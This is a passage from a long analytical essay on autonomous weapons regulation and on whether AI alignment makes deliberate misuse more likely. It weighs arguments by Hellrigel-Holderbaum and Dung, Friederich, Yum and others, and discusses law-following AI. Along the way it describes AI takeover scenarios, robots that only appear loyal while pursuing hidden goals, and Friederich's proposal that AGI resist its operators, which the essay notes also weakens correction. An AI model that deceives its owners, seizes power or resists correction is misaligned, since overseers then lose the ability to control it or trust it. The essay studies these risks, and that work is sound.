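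Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, as Anews reported. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, counted more than 95 states that spoke in favor of a treaty in Geneva. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed starting binding negotiations at once.

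States that want a treaty argue that a commander cannot obey the laws of war if he doesn't know what his weapon will attack. Those laws require him to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, and both duties depend on judgements about particular people in particular places. If a machine misjudges, a court may find nobody to hold responsible, because the commander did not choose the victim and the programmer knew nothing about the place attacked. Many of these states also fear that weapons that armies buy in bulk will soon reach criminals.

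States on the other side reply that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, so a commander who releases a machine he can't control is breaking them. The United States has argued in earlier rounds that autonomous functions can make weapons more accurate and spare civilians. Opponents also doubt that anyone could verify a ban. Verification would be harder than counting missiles, because a drone that needs a pilot may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly turn the first into the second. China supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defines them so narrowly that few armies would want one anyway. To meet its definition, a weapon must be impossible to stop once it starts, among other conditions.

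The point about existing law is correct but doesn't settle much, because the laws of war already forbade indiscriminate attacks when most of the world banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. LeBlanc argues that armed robots are nothing new, since a landmine also kills whatever touches it, friend or enemy. The comparison is odd, because governments outlawed the mine for that reason. A better objection is that a ban on aiming autonomous weapons at people would be hard to verify. It would rely heavily on soldiers, engineers and journalists to report violations, although armies would also find it harder to train openly with a forbidden weapon or sell it to their allies.

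Governments could also follow the example of the mine ban. When the convention's members failed to agree on a ban, willing governments negotiated a treaty outside it, where no single state could block them. The General Assembly could do the same for autonomous weapons, since it votes by majority. But the countries with the most weapons may stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with mines. Members can also leave. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the mine ban since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they wanted mines on their borders. The convention has done better with blinding lasers, which its members banned in 1995 before any army had used them widely. Few generals thought they needed those lasers to win a war, whereas many think they will need autonomous drones.

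A binding treaty on autonomy would also not have covered most of the acts described here, because people controlled the weapons. Russian pilots steered the drones in Kherson, Dallas police drove the robot, and the Islamic State's men dropped the grenades themselves. Attacks on civilians were already illegal. A treaty would still be worth having, because it could stop autonomy from making such attacks much larger by keeping weapons that need no pilots off the market.

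### The robots nobody writes about

Adding up the known cases is a poor way to judge whether humans can be trusted with robots, because journalists report robots that kill and seldom report those that sit in a police garage for a decade. Hundreds of American police forces have owned bomb-disposal robots since 2016, and Dallas remains the only widely known case of a force deliberately using one to kill someone. One case is too few to pin down the rate, since it is compatible with a true average of anything from about 0.03 to 5.6 such killings over the same period. Even the top of that range would be low compared with the roughly one thousand people American police shoot dead each year.

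Some good uses briefly make the news. In March 2024 a man barricaded in a house in Massachusetts shot a police robot dog, a Boston Dynamics Spot called Roscoe, three times. Without the robot, an officer might have walked in. Far more often, the robot finds nobody or the suspected bomb is just a suitcase, and the news doesn't cover it. Refusals also tend to go unreported. If a police chief has turned down a plan like the one in Dallas, there may be no record of it outside his office.

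Secrecy and publicity also distort the picture. Armies classify their failures, and as Anews notes, public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack. So nobody can give a reliable count of killings by autonomous weapons, and a low count would be poor evidence that there have been few. Armed groups keep footage of their hits and delete footage of their misses, which makes their drones look deadlier than they are. Companies announce contracts and delivery targets but usually don't publicise trials that go badly. The attacks in Kherson are well documented because the victims' neighbours could talk to investigators and some of the attackers published their own videos. A government that used drones against its own people in a region closed to journalists might leave much less evidence.

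Better counting would correct the rate, but the Kherson campaign alone would still show that an organised force, with trained pilots and a clear view of the victims, can use robots to murder civilians for months. We can't infer from one campaign how common such forces are.

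## Why a robot that obeys better is also easier to misuse

The drones over Kherson went where their pilots steered them. If they had ignored half their commands, more civilians would have lived, but an engineer would still have treated this as a fault to fix. Engineers have long known how to make a small drone steer well, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable robot that makes its own plans will try to do what people want. Many safety researchers are working on this, and if they succeed, they will help everyone who gives robots orders, including people who order them to kill.

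According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024), humanity could solve alignment and still suffer a catastrophe because people use AI recklessly or to cause harm deliberately. More troublingly, progress on alignment may make deliberate harm more likely.

### The dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present the problem as a dilemma about AGI, with or without a robot body.

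Suppose first that engineers build an AGI whose goals differ from the ones they intended. Power, resources and staying switched on are useful for achieving almost any goal. An AGI able to dominate humanity would therefore have a reason to do so, whatever its final goal. This idea, known as the instrumental convergence thesis, is the most common reason for expecting a misaligned AGI to attempt a takeover.

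If the engineers succeed, the AGI does what the people in charge of it want. It can still dominate humanity, so those people can use it to do so. They could seize power openly, take control in secret or manipulate populations into accepting them as leaders. If several people each have an AGI, any of them could try. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that nobody can be trusted with so much power.

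Both sides of the dilemma depend on the AGI being powerful enough to dominate humanity. Anyone who fears that it could do this on its own should therefore also fear that it could do so on someone's orders. People who doubt that machines will ever be that powerful have less reason to worry about either danger.

The claim about takeover is more disputed. Sharadin (2024) argues that extreme power usually serves a goal no better than moderate power does, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for an AGI far superior to humans, and that many goals have no natural stopping point. An AI whose goal is to maximise pleasure can always use more power, whereas having fun tonight requires little.

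Another objection is that an AGI might act on habits picked up in training rather than consistently pursue a single goal. They answer that it would still be able to plan, and that the habits that survive training because they are useful could include seeking power. They consider the case for expecting a takeover credible but not established. They add that even if that case fails, people would be right to worry about AGI, as they would about superintelligent aliens on their way to Earth whose goals were unknown.

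### Friederich's permanent danger

The philosopher Simon Friederich had already argued in 2023 that aligned AGI would be dangerous, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build on his argument. He uses "aligned" in the narrow sense, with the AGI's operators as the target. He describes three kinds of catastrophe that could follow:

- Operators could use the AGI as a weapon more versatile than a nuclear arsenal, perhaps by manipulating or displacing the people who control nuclear weapons.
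- They could set up a lasting dictatorship, with automated surveillance to deal with opponents at home and military superiority to deal with enemies abroad. Research on extending life might even spare the dictator the problem of succession.
- A dictator could hand more and more decisions to the AGI until it held the power itself, so that a catastrophe that began as misuse would end as a loss of control.

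Friederich admits that each scenario is very speculative. His main claim is that some misuse with lasting, worldwide consequences will probably happen eventually, even if the first operators are benevolent. Power may corrupt them, or other people may replace them.

He supports this with Bostrom's distinction between transition risks and state risks. Misalignment is mainly a transition risk, which may be very high at first but falls to nearly zero once people know how to build aligned AGI and do so. Aligned AGI creates a state risk, which lasts as long as the AGI exists. If the chance of catastrophic misuse were 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over a century, using the many-holders formula with years in place of holders.

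That calculation depends heavily on the yearly chance staying the same. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every year, as courts, armies and inspectors learned to watch the operators, the total chance of a catastrophe would never reach 2 per cent. So a danger can be permanent without making disaster nearly certain. Friederich's conclusion holds only if institutions don't improve fast enough, and he gives a reason to expect this. If a political leader ignored the legal limits on his use of AGI, the AGI would not resist him, and the officials responsible for stopping him would have to do so while he had its help.

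His remedy is to build AGI that follows no particular person's intentions. It would respect human rights, contribute to human welfare and resist anyone who tried to take it over. He compares it to a university protected by academic freedom, and in some respects to a constitutional court. He calls this a symbiosis between humans and AGI, and grants that people who use "alignment" more broadly might call such an AGI aligned.

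An AGI that resists a dictator may also resist engineers who have found a mistake in its goals. Friederich expects such systems to develop some preferences that nobody planned, perhaps about whether people should live in cities, and accepts that a serious conflict between those preferences and human welfare would be catastrophic. His proposal therefore reduces the risk that operators will misuse the system, but also takes away some of their ability to correct it.

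### Yum's argument from easy alignment

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, raises a similar worry about one proposed way of aligning AI, which is to build language agents. A language agent is an AI system built around a large language model, with its goals, beliefs and plans stored as sentences in text files. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini proposed in 2023 that such agents would be easier to align than traditionally trained AI systems.

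One of Yum's examples, which resembles the moved-coin experiment, shows why. An AI that had learned to open chests where keys were scarce kept hoarding keys where they were plentiful. A language agent can read that its goal is to open chests and that keys are useful for this, so it should collect only as many keys as it needs. People can also read its plans to see why it acts as it does.

Yum accepts that this could work, and turns it into an argument against the proposal:

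1. Language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions.
2. So they make it easier to align AI with intentions that are likely to lead to harm.
3. So people become more likely to build harmful AI, and language agents will probably do more harm than good.

It is hard to deny that the second claim follows from the first, because harmful intentions are human intentions too. The argument also applies to people who aren't malicious. Yum mentions drunk people who give reckless instructions, and someone who builds an AI to help a political party without realising that malicious people run it.

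The last step is the weak one because it requires weighing the harm against the good. Yum gives three reasons for pessimism. First, some harms, such as extinction caused by an engineered disease, are irreversible, while no benefit guarantees survival forever. Second, criminals can deploy their systems at once, while a tool that detects cancer has to go through testing and approval. Third, maintaining a benefit usually takes more work than causing a harm.

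He also considers the objection that bad actors can already do plenty of damage without language agents. He replies that easier alignment would most obviously help people who couldn't build AI systems themselves, but even powerful organisations struggle to make AI behave as intended in new situations. Still, he thinks it would be rash to conclude that people should avoid language agents entirely.

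### Nobody outside the target

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree with much of this but reject one version of the argument, an attempt to derive a risk of misuse from the meaning of "alignment" alone. On that version, an aligned AGI pursues the goals of the people in its alignment target and gives no weight to anyone else's, so those people can use it against outsiders, and nothing in its own goals will hold them back.

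Suppose Anna owns a household robot that cooks, cleans and helps her elderly father, Paul, out of bed. Paul lives with her and has savings of his own. If the robot's alignment target is Anna alone, and she wants to stop Paul from phoning his lawyer, the robot will take away his phone and give no weight to his wish to make the call.

But the target could include everyone whose interests matter morally for their own sake. Paul would then be included, along with Anna, the neighbours and perhaps the cat, and nobody would be left for the robot to disregard. So alignment doesn't imply misuse by definition. Whether it makes misuse more likely in practice is an empirical question.

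This is a good answer to an argument about definitions, but it protects Paul less than it may seem to, because being included in the target doesn't mean counting equally. In Hibbard's formula, a robot could give Anna a weight of 0.99 and split the remaining 0.01 among everyone else, and Paul would still lose his phone.

Giving everyone equal weight may not protect Paul either. Suppose Anna and her two brothers each value getting his savings at 4, while he values keeping them at 10. A robot that adds these up would help them take the money, by 12 to 10. To be safe for Paul, a robot that serves everyone also needs a rule about what it may not do to one person for the benefit of others.

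Another problem is that companies have a commercial incentive to align AI with its users, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, since a more useful system is worth more to them. Here that means aligning the robot with Anna, who is the customer, rather than with Paul.

### Partial alignment

Alignment also comes in degrees. Anna's robot might share her goals closely enough never to fight her for control of the house, but follow complicated instructions too loosely to carry out a month-long scheme against Paul. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hope that AGI can likewise be aligned enough to prevent a takeover, but not enough to make catastrophic misuse likely.

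They suggest research on AI that acts from habit instead of planning, and on suitable limits for an AI's goals. A robot whose goal is to have the kitchen clean by six has no reason to do anything drastic once the kitchen is clean, but one whose goal is to keep the kitchen as clean as possible forever has a reason to keep Paul out permanently.

Partial alignment could also combine misuse and loss of control. The robot might obey Anna when she tells it to lock Paul in his room and then ignore her when she tells it to let him out. A powerful enough AI may need to obey only one terrible order to cause a catastrophe, so its unreliability over long projects is not much of a safeguard.

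### A robot that keeps up with its owner

In January, Anna wants Paul to be safe, well fed and free to manage his own money, and the robot has the same goals. By June she is in debt and wants his savings. If the robot is statically aligned with her, it keeps the goals she had in January and goes on helping Paul to phone his bank. If it is dynamically aligned, its goals change as hers do, and in June it starts hiding his bank statements.

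Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore think that dynamic alignment allows more misuse, and more sophisticated misuse. Long plans usually change along the way, so someone carrying out a harmful one needs an AI that adapts to each change. A static robot stops being useful to Anna as soon as she wants something that conflicts with its original goals.

The same rigidity is a problem when Anna changes her mind for good reasons. Suppose Paul learns in June that he has diabetes, and Anna wants the robot to stop baking for him. A static robot goes on making the cakes she wanted in January, so it is now misaligned with her even though it hasn't changed. With a kitchen robot, this leads to an unhealthy diet and an argument, but the same gap in an AGI could bring back the risk of takeover.

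Static alignment also protects Paul only if Anna meant well at the start. If she bought the robot to rob him and repented in June, a static robot would go on robbing him, while a dynamic one would stop. Robots fixed on a dictator's original goals might go on enforcing them after he died or changed his mind. So static alignment gives some protection against owners who turn bad later, but it makes bad original goals harder to change.

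It may be hard to tell from the outside which kind of alignment a robot has. A robot whose only goal is to do whatever Anna wants at the moment is dynamically aligned, even though that goal never changes. Training an AI to follow any instruction seems to produce dynamic alignment, while training it to fit one set of preferences seems to produce a more static kind. Current methods do some of both, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave the question of which matters more to further research.

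### What alignment methods do in practice

After rejecting the proof from definitions, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at how researchers try to align AI in practice. Most of this work is on language models, but they think it plausible that similar models will direct future robots.

One common method is training from human feedback. To train Anna's robot this way, people might watch pairs of recordings in which it lifts a patient out of bed, and choose the one they prefer. Engineers would train a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the robot's model until its behaviour scored well. In a variation called constitutional AI, an AI system gives the feedback instead. Developers usually aim for a system that is helpful, honest and harmless.

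But the procedure works just as well with other aims. If raters always preferred the recordings in which the patient was too frightened to complain, they would get a robot that frightened patients. The Anthropic researchers who developed constitutional AI acknowledged that their method also makes "pernicious systems" easier to train. Training a system to be harmless does make it harder to misuse, but a small amount of further training can undo this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suspect that a system with too little training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous, even without any training in harmlessness.

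Engineers can also directly change a model's activations, the large sets of numbers a neural network produces while it is working. Researchers can train a separate program to find patterns in the activations that go with, for example, honesty. They can then make the model more or less honest, depending on which pattern they insert. An engineer who could make Anna's robot more truthful in this way could probably also make it lie to Paul about who had phoned. West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, argue more generally that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier it may be for others to turn it towards opposing ones.

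Correctability, or corrigibility, means that people can correct a system's goals from outside. Many safety researchers want it because the first version of a powerful AI is likely to have mistakes. If Anna's robot has learned to put salt in the tea, she should be able to fix that. But a thief who gets her password can give the robot new goals as easily as she can.

People can both stop and redirect a correctable robot, and misuse depends mostly on the power to redirect it. A robot that anyone in the house could stop, but that only several people together could redirect, would be less useful to a thief and still fairly safe. But stopping robots can also be a form of attack, since a plotter who could switch off every robot guarding a parliament might not need to redirect any of them.

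How much each method helps a bad actor depends on their access. Anyone who can talk to an AI system can try to trick it into misbehaving. Training it on new feedback requires permission to retrain it, and changing its activations requires access to the model's internals, which usually only the developer has. Someone who steals a model's parameters, or downloads an open-weight model, can use nearly all the methods the developer can.

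Developers need no tricks to misuse a system, because their job is to shape its behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario, and add that a government could coerce decent designers into it.

An AGI with stable goals of its own might refuse to be misused, and if it had superhuman abilities, it would usually succeed in resisting. But few customers want an assistant that resists their instructions, and developers may fail to make it resist the right ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about an AGI that follows instructions well enough to cause a catastrophe but doesn't reliably resist people who ask for one.

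### Why robustness may be different

A robust system keeps behaving properly in unusual conditions, including when someone deliberately feeds it strange inputs. If Anna's robot is robust, it lifts Paul gently even in a dark room, and it doesn't drop him when a visitor recites a sentence designed to confuse it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think robustness research is a promising way to reduce the tension between preventing misuse and preventing misalignment. This research aims to make an AI system's existing behaviour more stable, not to change its goals or what it does. It therefore gives a malicious person no obvious new way to steer the system, and it could remove an existing one, tricking the system with carefully written prompts. But they note that a perfectly robust system couldn't be redirected, so a bad initial choice of goals would be harder to correct.

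That argument is convincing about misuse by users and burglars, but less so about misuse by designers. A company that wanted an army of robots loyal to its chief executive would also want that loyalty to be impossible to talk them out of. Robustness preserves whatever behaviour the designers put in, so it reduces misuse only when that behaviour was good.

They also see promise in AI control, which means designing safeguards that work even if the AI tries to get round them. More broadly, they propose looking for methods that make a takeover less likely without giving anyone fine-grained control over what an AI system does.

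Their conclusion about alignment is cautious. They examined only a few methods in a young, fast-changing field, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative". They also deny that a link between alignment and misuse would be enough reason to give up on alignment. Whether to give it up depends on how much each risk would change.

### The arithmetic

A simple formula makes this comparison exact. Let m be the chance that an AGI is misaligned, t the chance of a takeover if it is misaligned, and u the chance of catastrophic misuse if it is aligned. If those are the only two ways to a catastrophe, the total risk is:

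mt + (1 − m)u

This equals u + m(t − u), so lowering m reduces the total only if t is greater than u. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when researchers cut the chance of misalignment from 0.4 to 0.2.

| | t = 0.5, u = 0.1 | t = 0.5, u = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0.4 | 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26 | 0.20 + 0.36 = 0.56 |
| m = 0.2 | 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 | 0.10 + 0.48 = 0.58 |

The alignment work halves the risk of takeover whether or not misuse is likely. It reduces the total risk by almost a third when misuse is unlikely, but slightly increases the total risk when misuse is more likely than takeover.

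The formula also shows what Yum and his main critic disagree about. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini accepts that language agents would make alignment easier, that malicious use is a serious danger, and that reducing one risk may increase the other. But he doesn't accept that the approach is likely to do more harm than good. He argues that judging this requires comparing the chance of a safe outcome with and without the alignment strategy. Much of the harm that Yum lists, such as automated surveillance, depends on advances in computer vision and language models that will probably come either way, so it should be counted in both cases. Yum's list also leaves out a possible catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which the strategy is mainly meant to prevent.

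Yum argues that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly. His examples are translation software that garbled a name and an AI that was supposed to write Christmas carols but produced nonsense. In the formula, he is suggesting that t is low. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear a takeover are thinking of advanced systems that pursue the wrong goal competently. He is right that we can learn little about those systems from the carols. But while he gives reasons to doubt Yum's conclusion, he gives no evidence that t is greater than u, so their exchange doesn't settle the sign of the effect.

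The formula counts takeover and misuse as equally bad, and the answer can change if they aren't. Suppose takeover is twice as bad as misuse, perhaps because it is more likely to end in extinction. If u is 0.6, reducing m from 0.4 to 0.2 then lowers the weighted total from 0.76 to 0.68, so the alignment work is worth doing after all.

It also holds u fixed while m changes, though societies could lower both. If governments brought u down from 0.6 to 0.3 while researchers cut m to 0.2, the total would fall from 0.56 to 0.34. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect many social measures to reduce both kinds of risk, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outsiders to assess AI systems before release, and making developers liable for harm. They also suggest that the spread of robots might provoke a stronger response than software has, because governments tend to regulate the physical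 world more strictly than the virtual one.

Finally, the formula assumes that people put the AGI to work whether or not it is aligned. But Anna wouldn't buy a robot that obviously ignored her. If developers refused to release visibly misaligned AGI, alignment work could take an AGI from the laboratory to millions of users, some of whom would misuse it. The benefits of aligned AI would be greater too, but the formula leaves them out because it counts only catastrophes.

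### Robots that only seem loyal

The formula counts catastrophic misuse only when the AGI is aligned, an assumption that needs closer testing. The reasoning is that operators who can't get an AI system to do what they want can't use it to carry out their plans. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are careful to say only that misuse seems to require a sufficient degree of alignment.

Suppose training rewarded Anna's robot for quiet evenings, and it now wants only a quiet house. Anna tells it to lock Paul in his room. It obeys because Paul makes less noise behind a closed door, and she concludes that it is loyal. A week later she invites friends round, and the robot locks her in too, because guests would make noise.

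Anna misused the robot to harm Paul even though it never shared her goals. Her plan required its behaviour to match her orders only until the door was shut. A coup plotter may likewise need only a few nights of obedience, which is a much weaker requirement than alignment.

People plotting to misuse an AI also act on how reliable they believe it is. Yum imagines a powerful organisation that wants to make biological weapons with AI but hesitates because the AI might make an unintended error. If its members could read the system's "thoughts" in plain language, they might feel safe enough to go ahead. Yum points out that this would be dangerous even if they were wrong to feel safe. Filan's chief executive, who wonders whether his secretly loyal AI is deceiving him too, would likewise lose his best reason for restraint if he believed he could read its thoughts.

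So misalignment protects against misuse mostly when people can see it. A robot that openly ignores orders is useless to a plotter and frightens him off, but a secretly disloyal one can still serve him without alarming him, at least at first.

Suppose m is the chance that an AGI is misaligned, t is the chance that a misaligned AGI takes over, v is the chance that it doesn't take over but somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe, and u is the chance that somebody uses an aligned AGI to cause one. The total risk is then m(t + v) + (1 − m)u, so better alignment, which reduces m, lowers the risk whenever t + v is greater than u. With t at 0.5, u at 0.6 and v at 0.2, cutting m from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the total from 0.64 to 0.62. If v were 0, the same cut would raise the total from 0.56 to 0.58. The case against alignment research is therefore weaker if people can misuse an AGI that isn't really aligned.

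The case against research that only makes AI seem loyal becomes stronger. Such research would leave m at 0.4, but it might raise v from 0 to 0.2, because people would trust systems they used to avoid. The total would then rise from 0.56 to 0.64, without any reduction in the risk of takeover. A developer who trains away every visible sign of disobedience, and can't tell whether the underlying goals have changed, may only be making the AI seem loyal.

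Some catastrophes of this kind are both misuse and AI takeover. For example, a general might order a disloyal AI to seize the capital, only for the AI to remove him a month later. In *Reframing AGI threat models*, Ngo (2024) argues that the distinction breaks down as AI becomes more independent, because misusing such a system mostly means telling it to act on its own. He proposes thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that pursue power illegitimately together.

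That is a sensible way to count such events, since nobody has to decide whether the general or the AI was to blame. But people who want to end the harm still need to know whose goals the machines are following. If the police persuade Anna to give up, a robot loyal to her will unlock Paul's door when she tells it to, while the robot whose goal is a quiet house will keep it locked.

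## Robots that refuse harmful orders

Whichever robot Anna has, Paul stays locked in his room at least until she relents. He would be better off if the robot had refused to lock him in. If robots could refuse their controllers' harmful orders, bad owners and rulers would be much less dangerous.

### Asimov's laws

The best-known rules for such a robot come from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", which gives robots three laws. A robot must not harm a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the other two laws. Preventing harm ranks above obedience, so Anna's robot would refuse to lock Paul in, whatever she told it.

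The ranking is clear, but the meaning of "harm" isn't. A robot that may never hurt anyone can't lift Paul out of bed when his hip is sore. If it may hurt him for his own good, it has to judge what his good is. The clause about inaction causes more trouble. Paul has diabetes and likes cake, so the robot would have to take the cake away, and perhaps Anna's cigarettes and the neighbour's motorcycle too. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world's economy quietly take charge of humanity to protect it. A rule that would prevent misuse thus leads to a loss of control, though a gentle one.

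Whether an act is harmful also depends on the setting. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that picks up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table, which is fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing away dinner. They also recall that roboticists, asked in 2009 about building in Asimov's laws, answered that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" By 2025 language models let engineers give a robot rules in plain English instead of code, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm.

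### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

A weapon can't follow a general ban on harm, but it might follow the laws of war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that autonomous robots could eventually obey those laws better than human soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it can't identify a target. It feels no fear or anger, and it may have better sensors than a soldier and combine information from more sources. It could also monitor the humans it fights beside and report their crimes.

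His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines serving in Iraq:

- About 10 per cent said that they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property without need.
- Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.
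- 17 per cent thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.
- 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, which supports Arkin's point about emotion. But these are answers to a questionnaire, and Arkin had no robots whose conduct he could compare with the soldiers'. He conceded that it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed, and listed "daunting problems", including how to make a robot tell combatants from civilians.

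The figures on reporting also look less bleak for a group than for an individual. If 55 per cent of soldiers would report the killing of an innocent person, and eight of them saw it and decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it is 99.8 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, because comrades put pressure on one another and people act less bravely than they say they would in surveys. Still, a human army contains many possible witnesses, whereas the designers of a robot army decide how many it has, and its commander may control where their reports go.

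Arkin also cites a study from the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of 400 American infantrymen had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since questioned how its author, S. L. A. Marshall, arrived at his numbers. If they are roughly right, soldiers' reluctance to fire hinders a general fighting a just war, but it also helps protect a crowd in a public square when soldiers are ordered to shoot, and replacing those soldiers with robots would remove that protection.

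The roboticist Noel Sharkey, one of Arkin's critics, doubted that machines could distinguish civilians from combatants in the confusion of real fighting. Better sensors may weaken that objection over time, but they don't weaken a second one, which concerns the people in command. Arkin lists the reasons why humans kill civilians in war, including revenge, profit, punishment and genocidal thinking, and says that they are alien to artificial intelligence. But a robot can carry out its commander's revenge without wanting revenge itself. A force that wants attacks like those in Kherson would either not buy Arkin's robots or remove his limits before using them. His proposal is a promising way to prevent unlawful killings by frightened or furious soldiers whose superiors want them to obey the law, but it does much less when the superiors don't want the law obeyed.

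### Loyal within the law

Arkin expected engineers to translate the laws of war into formal logic. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) think that AI systems can now work from the ordinary text of laws. They propose a much broader duty, under which AI agents would be loyal to the people they work for but refuse illegal actions, even when those people order them. By an AI agent they mean a system that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer. They leave robotics aside because it has progressed more slowly, though the government AI agents they worry about could operate military drones or give orders to soldiers. Their argument also applies easily to a robot that plans its own actions.

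They contrast the law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which is also loyal but breaks the law whenever doing so helps its owner and it expects to get away with it. A henchman would obey most laws most of the time, like a getaway driver who keeps to the speed limit. They warn that, by default, there may be a market for henchmen.

The duty would not cover every law. Its proponents care most about the core of criminal law, constitutional law and the basic law on injuries to others, and much less about jaywalking. They would also let an agent take some legal risks, since people often can't be sure how a law applies. They think the case for the duty is strongest where AI replaces government officials.

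O'Keefe and colleagues want respect for the law built into AI. Fear of punishment restrains human officials, at least a little, but nobody can jail or bankrupt software. In one of their examples, a prisoner needs medicine every day for a month or he will suffer permanent damage to his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to withhold the medicine. In the United States the prisoner can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden does the same, the prisoner can't sue it because it isn't a legal person, he can't sue the staff because it deceived them, and in some states he can't sue the government either.

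Many laws depend on what the offender intended or knew, which is hard to establish for a machine. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking instead whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that acts that are harmless when a human does them may be harmful when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, a person may usually stand on the pavement and look at a journalist's house, so a thousand robots could take turns doing so for a year without any of them breaking a law written for people.

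### Who interprets the law

If a president orders a law-following robot to surround the legislature, the robot has to decide whether the order is legal. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways to decide. The robot could rely on its own reading of the law, but then it might act on a bizarre conclusion. Or it could predict how a court would rule, which ties its behaviour to a human authority.

The second method has gaps too. Some rules that bind the executive will probably never come before a court. The robot also has to leave certain facts out of its prediction. If it expected the president to bribe the judge or pardon everyone involved, it might correctly predict that nobody would be convicted, but the order would still be illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the robot to American federal judges, who sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would rule but aren't allowed to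 base the prediction on a judge being easy to bribe.

When the law is truly unclear, a robot could follow its best interpretation or stand aside and leave the matter to human soldiers. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from 2025 that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, would accept either. But standing aside can help a plotter who has only a few loyal units and needs the rest of the army not to intervene. And once no human soldiers are left, there is nobody to leave the matter to. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they reached a consensus.

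### When the lawgiver is the misuser

O'Keefe and colleagues admit that many immoral acts are legal, often rightly so, and that the law sometimes requires immoral acts. They still prefer law to morality as the limit on a machine, because its developers would choose the morality. In 2024 Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple, after Google had tried to make its pictures more varied. Critics concluded that a few developers were imposing their values on everyone. In a republic, elected legislatures make the laws, and courts can settle disputes about them.

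Building robots to refuse illegal orders is a good defence for a republic, but it does little to protect people who live under a dictator, whose decrees may be the law. China's leadership had declared martial law when General Xu refused to lead his men into Beijing, so a robot that followed Chinese law might well have obeyed the order.

An elected leader who wants to misuse law-following robots has to change the law first. This may be easy if he controls the legislature and has filled the courts with friends. But he has to do much of it in public, where opponents can vote against each step or challenge it in court. If he had henchmen willing to break the law, he could give the order immediately. The delay is a substantial safeguard while elections and courts still work, but it helps very little once they have stopped working.

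O'Keefe proposed the idea in an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*. One reader objected that a robot that follows human preferences would already obey any obviously good law, so requiring it to follow the law adds nothing. That would be true if the robot followed everybody's preferences, but if it follows its owner's, the requirement protects everyone else.

### One order, three robots

Suppose a warehouse owner tells the robot at the entrance to keep the door shut. One version of the robot simply obeys, another obeys within the law, and a third acts on its own moral judgement.

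On a freezing night, people with nowhere to sleep ask to come into a heated, nearly empty warehouse. The owner orders his robot to let no one in. The order is cruel but lawful, because no local law obliges him to shelter anyone. If he were instead in another country, hiding a family whom the police had come to arrest because of their religion, the same order would be right, even though keeping the police out is a crime there.

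| The robot is trained to | Lawful but cruel: people freezing outside | Unlawful but right: a persecuted family inside |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Keeps the door shut | Keeps the door shut |
| Obey within the law | Keeps the door shut | Stops holding the door against the police |
| Use its own moral judgement | Lets the people in | Keeps the door shut |

The law-following robot does worst in these cases, where law and morality conflict, because it fails both groups. Suppose instead that the warehouse is on fire, and the owner wants the door shut so that his workers can't carry off the stock as they escape. The obedient robot lets them burn, while the other two open the door. Most of the misuse that people fear from robots, such as murder, coups and attacks on civilians, is also both wrong and illegal in most countries. A law-following robot would therefore prevent a great deal of misuse, even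 if it did nothing about ordinary cruelty.

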